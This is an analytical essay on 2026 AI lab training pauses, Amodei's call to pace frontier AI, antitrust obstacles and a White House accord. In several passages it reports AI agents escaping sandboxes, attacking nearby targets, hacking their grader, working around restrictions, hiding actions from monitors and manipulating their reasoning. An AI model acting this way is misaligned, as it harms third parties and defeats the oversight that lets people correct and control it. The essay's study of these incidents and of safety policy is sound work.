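Both causes probably played a part. Any company whose systems had just attacked another firm would shut something down while it fixed the fault, but OpenAI had promised in advance to stop because of a test result. Its Preparedness Framework defines a Critical model as one that can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In a letter that month asking the labs to pause, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted OpenAI's 2025 promise to "halt further development" at that level until strong safeguards were in place.

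OpenAI kept the promise in part. It slowed Astra's development on suspicion alone, which was more careful than waiting for proof. But it kept training at a smaller scale and continued some Astra work under the strictest controls. On 28 August it restarted the large run. Four days later, it formally rated Astra as Critical and, in the same document, judged the safeguards good enough for release. The formal rating didn't stop any work, because OpenAI had already decided that it could continue. Earlier in August, Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had locked the model down but noted that the company had no interest in an extended pause.

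Outsiders also could not measure how long the slowdown lasted. The Insider, a Russian news site citing The Guardian, reported that OpenAI would not say when it had begun or when work would return to its normal pace. If the hold on the large run began the day OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it lasted 38 days.

The case for restarting rested on new barriers around the training systems, wider monitoring and a set of tests. In one test, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and planted targets nearby, to see whether the models would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement in the behaviour that had led to the break-in, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker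 evidence about other kinds of failure.

### Eleven days in September

Weeks later, in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms the cause and the restart on 1 October. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" (running finished or partly trained models) 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. This second pause therefore covered internal use as well as training, and in that respect went further than the two-week pause.

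OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One of the flaws, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

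These discoveries are the best evidence that the September pause had a practical effect, since the company fixed security holes while training was stopped. They also cast doubt on its judgement in August that the same research systems were secure enough to restart its largest run.

OpenAI had said it would resume once it was confident in the new safeguards. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after resuming, so outsiders could not question that confidence beforehand. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

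While training was stopped, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model was more persistent in finishing tasks, but also more prone to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it. In the June withdrawal, the government made the decision instead, with few rules and little transparency. Moving the decision to a public body would answer Jackson's objection only if that body also had to publish its reasons.

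On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension restricted how the company tested its models but did not stop it from training them. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for training, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier models should train without live internet access, given the current state of alignment research and monitoring.

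### The stops by stage and cause

| What stopped | Stage | Cause | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos Preview | Release | Test result | Nine weeks until a model of the same class came out | Anthropic |
| Access to two Anthropic models | Release | Government order | 19 days | US Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's research jobs with code or internet tools | Internal use | Incident | Varied by job | OpenAI |
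| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for deployment | Training | Incident and test result | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Training | Incident and test result | Until 28 August, start undisclosed | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning and internal inference | Training and internal use | Incident | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Test result | Planned October release cancelled | OpenAI |
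| Live internet access in Anthropic's evaluations | Internal use | Incident | From 9 October | Anthropic |

The training stops were short, and each voluntary stop in the table was a response to a particular event or test result. No lab stopped because it thought overall progress was too fast, which is what pacing would mean. The companies decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may review such decisions, but neither is an outside body.

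OpenAI's detailed accounts of both pauses mention reinforcement learning and running models, but not pretraining, which its chief scientist regards as the stage that creates a model's intelligence. If pretraining continued, OpenAI was slowing the work that draws out its models' abilities but may still have been building stronger underlying models. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of one model, Business Today reported, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* puts the delay in training its next model at six weeks or more.

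Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists three less flattering explanations that cynics might offer for the pauses: the labs wanted to keep newcomers out, to cut spending before selling shares to the public, or to cover for a shortage of chips. A shortage could explain why a lab would put off its largest run, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses even more computing power. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects to put the engineers on security. A company that only wanted to save chips would have had no reason to move them. A two-week pause also saves little money, because a lab still pays for most of its data centres when they are idle.

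### Did rivals catch up?

For a few weeks in August it looked as if all the frontier labs had slowed down. Siegler compared it to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. They also did not all act as if they had one. Asked about OpenAI's pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. By early November a Washington Post report, cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, found that both OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models.

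OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". The two pauses total 25 days, so a rival that trained at full speed throughout would have gained roughly 25 days at most on the models the pauses covered, plus whatever OpenAI lost by delaying its largest run. A loss of 25 days would erase a three-week lead but leave most of a six-month one. Public releases can't show which lead is closer to the truth, because labs release major models months apart and a 25-day difference is too small to detect at that interval.

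Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, had argued that it had become rational for a lab to stop alone. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the danger had grown so great that the labs were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and that if one lab stopped, others could follow more easily. OpenAI's two-week pause in August is weak evidence against him, since Anthropic immediately responded by explaining why it didn't need one. But OpenAI kept some training going throughout, and it announced the pause only once it was apparently over, so no competitor had the chance to join. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, though he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. He would not have been willing to help OpenAI resume work on capabilities without far stronger assurances than it had given in public.

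In an essay of 30 November, described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's leaders said the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can slow first and can observe its follower. OpenAI slowed without being able to observe its rivals, and for weeks it also kept them from knowing when its pause began and when work restarted.

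## Four lab leaders call for a slower pace, September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, all endorsed it within nine hours. The leaders of four rival labs had called on the same day for the whole field to slow down. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement together in 2023, but it contained no call to slow down. OpenAI's pause in August was a response to its own troubles.

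### The week before the essay

OpenAI's chief scientist had published his own warning, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September. In it, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared minimum safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce.

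Pachocki's most specific worry is about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading it to learn how a model's training carries over to new situations. He says this method is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do much more without writing any of it down.

Pachocki also explains why OpenAI keeps going. The company steers its research toward recursive self-improvement because it considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier", but he doesn't say that greatly accelerating such research is the right collective choice. OpenAI gives less priority to other goals, such as making its models better at mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, would prefer to reverse these priorities and blames competitive pressure for them.

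Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls Pachocki's position circular because its answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument can work if defenders stay ahead of attackers. But Pachocki's most urgent example is a "narrow window" for using the best available models to secure critical systems, and OpenAI already has those models.

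OpenAI published figures on its acceleration the same day. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, Kahn reports. That measures effort rather than results, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. The company said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

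Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that he and others there do worry about this, and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into a fourth organisation during cybersecurity tests.

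Amodei was writing at an awkward moment for his company, which gave him reason both to address the danger and to want to be seen addressing it.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second reason is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

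Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because labs switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and they will presumably want to measure stronger models the same way.

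Amodei's plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, with desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government help, including an exemption from antitrust law.
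- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He describes several levels of international agreement. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require testing before release or put a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the last would be a full pause. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety.

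Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A speed limit would therefore depend on the inspectors from the first step, or on instruments that don't exist yet.

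Amodei hopes pacing will allow an extra year or two of alignment research, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. He says pacing does not mean "halting model training or technical progress", and the plan does not require Anthropic to stop anything unilaterally.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed to

Musk was the first to respond, writing "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. He made no commitments for his own lab, by then renamed SpaceXAI. He also reshared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors give each other early access to their models to review them for security risks before release. A lab could accept this check on releases without slowing its training.

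At 12:30 Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called giving independent evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The day before, he had said that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, preferably together with the industry. On the Sunday he added that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start giving people confidence in its safety.

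Hassabis replied at seven in the evening that the essay "points towards the right path forward". He wrote that the details needed working through but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". He made no new promise for Google DeepMind and pointed to his July proposal to create an industry-wide standards body for frontier AI. The body would develop ways of assessing models and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests related to national security. According to Business Standard, it would also test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. In one respect his reply goes further than the other two, because it names an institution that could decide when to slow down.

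Altman was the only one of the three to make a new commitment that day, and it concerned access for inspectors. None of the four leaders named a training run his company would delay or a limit on its rate of progress. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also backed the evaluators and asked for mechanisms "to make this more than just talk".

### What an admission is worth

The leaders of AI labs see unreleased models and the results of failed experiments that outsiders don't. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his expectation of recursive self-improvement on "internal results". This access makes lab leaders more reliable on some questions than on others. Pachocki is probably the best-placed person in the world to say that OpenAI's monitoring is getting weaker. But whether a swarm of agents could keep control of the internet for long depends just as much on how network operators and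 governments would respond, and lab leaders have no special knowledge of that.

Their beliefs also influenced their choice of career. People who thought AI would never amount to much did not found AI labs, so we should expect the founders to think it could be enormously powerful. A former sceptic who joined a lab and came away frightened would be better evidence.

Outsiders can't examine the internal results either. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, agreed with Pachocki's warning but said that such warnings could look like self-interested hype unless OpenAI explained more about the reasons for them, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*.

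People also tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker. American courts make an exception to the hearsay rule for them, on the theory that few people say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. But a call for every lab to slow down may not hurt the person making it, because whoever is ahead stays ahead if all labs slow equally. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

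The leaders' specific admissions went against their commercial interests more clearly than their general call to slow down did. Pachocki told potential customers that the main tool for catching misbehaviour in OpenAI's models was losing its value. Amodei wrote that incidents like the one at OpenAI, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic too. Neither statement helps to sell AI agents to customers such as banks, so both deserve more weight than the general call, although they attracted much less attention.

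All four leaders had said similar things before. Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" in 2025. In the week before Pachocki's essay, Altman said "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk had called for a pause in 2023. Stephanie Chan, who signed the July employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had already counted Hassabis among the leaders who supported the ability to slow down.

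This record makes it less likely that the leaders invented their fears in September. It also shows that a lab leader can hold such fears for years and keep accelerating AI development, so a leader's admission of danger has been a poor predictor of what the company will do next.

Amodei's view of slowing down changed during 2026. In January he published a long essay on AI's dangers, and Longport summarised him as saying that it was unrealistic to stop AI development or slow it significantly. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as affirming that Anthropic would keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. By September Amodei was asking for a slowdown, and he named two developments since January that he said had persuaded him. They may have changed his mind, or he may have cited them to justify a position he took for other reasons.

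### Marketing, a share sale and shutting out rivals

The week before Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told a conference that AI labs were emphasising security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. His explanation fits some of what the labs do. OpenAI, for instance, argues that defenders need its models. But it doesn't explain the resignations well, because Coxon and Benton were criticising the companies as they left.

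Others pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for stock market listings. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay Anthropic's listing. His full article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Anthropic was winning the race, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

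The effect of an alarming essay on a share price is less clear than the critics suggest. A warning that AI may soon be able to take over the internet does make the technology look powerful. But investors in a growing company are paying for growth, and Amodei was proposing to limit the rate of improvement.

The suspicion with the most basis in economics is that Amodei wants rules that will shut out competitors, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. If complying with a rule costs every company $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it, while a newcomer with $200 million spends half. The large company may be better off despite the cost if the newcomer leaves the market.

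Il Foglio makes this argument about the embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted and wanted the state to impose on everyone else. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which describes how illegal liquor sellers and preachers can both favour a ban on legal sales, and says Amodei is both at once. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading labs' request to relax competition rules "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that such rules will strangle new companies and that open-source models are the competitors Anthropic has most reason to fear.

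These critics are right about the incentive, but a rule isn't bad just because its supporters have a motive to back it. A law against unsafe lifts would benefit a company that made safe ones, and it would also benefit everyone who used a lift. The rules Amodei asked for would apply to frontier companies, which already spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model, and not to small firms that build products on other people's models. They would mainly burden well-funded challengers trying to reach the frontier, such as a developer of large open models.

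### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

An essay alone can't settle whether a leader is truly alarmed or mainly wants favourable rules. Suppose a truly alarmed leader had a 60% chance of publishing such an essay, and a leader who mainly wanted favourable rules had a 40% chance. A reader who began with even odds should then put the chance of real alarm at only 60%. If the leader also does something expensive that 30% of alarmed leaders would do but only 5% of the others, that chance rises to 90%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why an expensive act is better evidence than another essay.

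Altman offered a possible example on the day of the endorsements. He told Fortune that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Waiting gives up a large sum of money during a boom. But by Karpf's account, Anthropic was then outcompeting OpenAI, and a company in second place might prefer to wait even without safety concerns.

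Anthropic did not delay its share sale, and its shares began trading in November. That counts only somewhat against Amodei, because he could believe that frontier safety research needs the money. But the sale also gave Anthropic many more owners who expect it to grow.

The warnings continued after investors had paid, contrary to the share-sale theory's prediction that they would fade. On 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Amodei published his second essay, which proposed legislation and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary written the next day, relies mostly on the theory that Anthropic wants to control its regulators. The continued warnings are consistent with that theory, since favourable rules are just as useful to a company after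 it goes public.

One test of a leader's sincerity is how the proposed rules would treat his own company. A leader who only wanted protection from competitors would favour costs that fall equally on large and small firms, and evaluators friendly to his company. An honest leader should accept a limit that binds the front-runner first and lets others catch up, though none of the four offered one in September. He should also want inspectors who can impose penalties. Karpf notes that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as his precedent, matter because the government can punish the bank.

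A leader's views before he had power are also useful evidence. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Amodei is mostly honest because Amodei called for safety regulation long before he could hope to impose it. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for a system of testing and auditing, when Anthropic was a much smaller company and costly rules might have hurt it more than they hurt Google. That helps explain his support for regulation but not for slowing down, which he rejected at the time.

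On the Saturday night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks ignored the possibility that a lab sincerely wants a joint slowdown but expects to lose by slowing down alone. That defence became harder for Altman to use after he said on Sunday that OpenAI needn't wait. OpenAI stopped its frontier training about a week later, but it did so because of a security fault, so the stop doesn't show whether the company would have slowed down on principle.

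Even if the leaders were proven sincere, they could still be badly wrong about the danger. They could also be describing it correctly for cynical reasons.

### When a year's delay is worth it

Suppose, then, that the danger is real. Whether to slow down still depends on what people would lose by waiting. A year's delay is worth it if

Δp × V > B

where Δp is the fall in the chance of catastrophe that the year brings, V is what a catastrophe would destroy, and B is the benefit that people forgo.

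For simplicity, the two cases below measure everything in lives. About 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million die each year. Both cases assume that a catastrophe would kill everyone and that advanced AI, once it arrives, would prevent a third of deaths. Each year of waiting would then mean 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented.

| | Higher risk, year well used | Lower risk, year mostly wasted |
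|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without delay | 10% | 1% |
| Chance after a year's delay | 8% | 0.9% |
| Expected lives saved by the delay | 160 million | 8 million |
| Lives lost by waiting | 20 million | 20 million |
| Is the delay worth it? | Yes | No |

The break-even point is a fall of 0.25 percentage points. The 10% is close to Hubinger's figure. Altman also used 10% when he told Fortune it was "unacceptable" to take "like a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody", though he may not have been giving his own estimate.

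The formula depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but expects labs to waste the year and reduce it only to 9.9% should oppose the delay. This is why Amodei insists on how labs use the time. If only the careful labs slow down and a careless one takes the lead, the delay increases the risk.

Amodei discusses the benefits, which deserve serious attention. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI prevented every death, waiting a year would mean 60 million preventable deaths, and the break-even point would rise to 0.75 points. The first case in the table would still pass. Strictly, one should count these benefits only in futures without a catastrophe, which slightly reduces the expected loss from waiting.

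Slowing down may also delay AI progress less than it seems. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up this view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could lead governments to shut down far more AI work than a careful schedule would have delayed. Nick Reese, who used to work on technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether the planes arrive on time and haven't crashed.

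People who also count future generations value avoiding extinction at far more than 8 billion lives. For them, almost any real reduction in the risk justifies a year's wait, so the only dispute is whether a slowdown would reduce the risk at all.

### Those who want a full stop, and those who reject slowing

The same formula is a problem for Amodei because it doesn't limit the delay to a year or two. Suppose that in the first case, each further year also removes a fifth of the remaining danger. The second year cuts the risk from 8% to 6.4%, which is still well above the break-even point. On these numbers, ten one-year delays in a row would each be worth it. Amodei could reply that alignment research would slow down long before then without new models to study. He would then need to say roughly when, and why after two years rather than five.

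People who want to stop altogether make a similar complaint. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The argument for stopping is that if nobody knows how to align a system smarter than people, slowing down would only briefly delay the same catastrophe, so labs should stop until somebody does know. Senator Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Gina Neff, who directs a technology centre at Cambridge University, instead criticised Pachocki's plan to rely on AI agents inside the company when stricter regulation could address harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and lost jobs.

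A full stop would be easier to define and verify than a slower pace. But it gives up more for each year it lasts, and it needs the agreement of labs that would not even promise to slow down.

Some critics accept that AI carries risks but don't want the leading labs to manage them. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was hit in the July attack, said that safety would not "be solved behind the closed doors of a handful of frontier labs". He asked to join Anthropic's evaluators and argued for more openness. Sacks and others warned that a slowdown would let China catch up, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead allows.

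Huang had not responded to the essay when The Indian Express collected reactions. He had earlier accused Amodei of trying to take charge of the industry in the belief that nobody else could build AI safely. Amodei called the accusation an "outrageous lie". The question of self-interest applies to Huang too, since Nvidia sells the chips that labs might buy fewer of in a slowdown, and in the same month it agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. But Huang's side had the more powerful supporter in President Trump, who called the fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay.

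## Washington's response: antitrust law, a voluntary accord and pause bills

Amodei wanted competing labs to agree on limits to how fast they improve their models. Such an agreement may be illegal in the United States, so he asked the government for help. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. Congress could order one, but by early December 2026 it had passed no law on the pace of AI.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

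Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some kinds, such as deals to fix prices or cut output, because these almost always hurt customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how an agreement harms competition against how it improves it. Both approaches apply only to agreements, so a lab that decides by itself to stop training, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, has no antitrust problem.

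Holding back an innovation can also be a restraint of trade. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The defendants settled without admitting to a conspiracy. An agreement among AI labs to delay stronger models would look similar, except that it would delay something dangerous rather than something that protects people.

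That difference is of limited help to the labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh this argument, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good and only Congress can make an exception. The labs' main argument for a joint slowdown, that competition between them is dangerous, is close to the engineers' argument.

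Joint work that leaves each lab free to compete carries much less antitrust risk. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources as forms of collaboration, and worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny deters labs even from work that clearly does good. Labs can share a test of whether a model will attack other computers without agreeing on when to train or release one. A lab can also explain how a model escaped its sandbox so that rivals can close the same hole, but exchanging training schedules is riskier because it would help labs match each other's speed. Labs can also lobby together for a law, since courts protect petitions to the government, and obeying that law afterwards is not a private deal.

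Conditional promises are hard to make safely under these antitrust rules. The details that make such a promise useful also make it easier for a rival to accept, and once a rival accepts, the two companies have an agreement. Anthropic's offer in June to pause if others verifiably did was probably legally safe, partly because it lacked the terms it would have needed to work.

### The subscribers' suit

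On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies improve their models more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei.

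The plaintiffs accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, but they call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They oppose rivals privately agreeing on how fast everyone develops AI, but they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

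The plaintiffs will have trouble proving coordination. The four leaders endorsed a direction but committed to no particular slowdown. Courts usually require more than similar statements from rivals, since companies in the same situation often make them without any agreement. The plaintiffs also date the coordination back to July and the statement about "intense competitive pressure", but that was an employees' letter, and xAI was missing from it. They would also have to show that subscribers lost something, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models through the autumn. No ruling had been reported by early December.

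Even a weak suit can make a company's lawyers cautious, because antitrust plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. If 20 million subscribers each lost a dollar's worth of service a month, the companies would owe $720 million for one year.

### A waiver, or no need to wait

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs "or at least enable" them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before giving people more confidence in its safety. The two disagree less than it seems, because Altman was talking about steps a lab can take alone, such as admitting evaluators. Amodei also wanted labs to agree on limits to progress, and labs that did so without an exemption or a law would be taking a real legal risk.

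A waiver from the Justice Department might not protect them either. The department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but private parties, such as the four subscribers, can still sue. A full exemption generally has to come from Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who has pushed for AI regulation, told a hearing that there is "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to "the most powerful companies in the history of the world", Huamani reports.

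Antitrust specialists mostly want something more modest. The two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for safe harbours (activities the agencies promise not to challenge) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A Lawfare article suggests Congress could copy the exemption it already gives companies that share information about cyber threats. Former antitrust officials answering an earlier question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* also wanted safe harbours back. When the Chamber asked antitrust experts about AI in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

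Such guidance could make joint testing and incident reports easier. But the agencies can't change the Sherman Act, so their guidance could not legalize an agreement among labs to limit their pace. It would therefore help least with the part of Amodei's plan that concerns pace.

### Trump's answer

Trump replied two days after the essay, asking when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and dismissed the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* His question weakens his case, because leaders who call for rules that would ruin their own labs are speaking against their own interests, which is a reason to take them seriously. Sacks suspected that the rules would protect the labs from competitors, but in that case they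 wouldn't bankrupt the labs.

On 22 September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was announcing that the government would replace the word "artificial" with "super", because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. He did not appear to know that researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so the remark is weaker evidence of policy than it seems.

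Trump objected to general rules that would slow the industry down, but not to all government control of AI companies. His administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Others, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

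- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees all this and receives the reports.

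The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Nothing in the four layers limits the pace of development. A lab could double its rate of progress and still comply, provided its controls kept up. An auditor might find a fault that delays a model while engineers fix it, but the accord sets no level of danger at which training must stop. It also gives nobody outside the company the power to stop training. The outside auditor reports to the board, and the accord doesn't require the reports to be published.

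On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it. The board committee is supposed to prevent this, but its members also answer for the company's commercial success.

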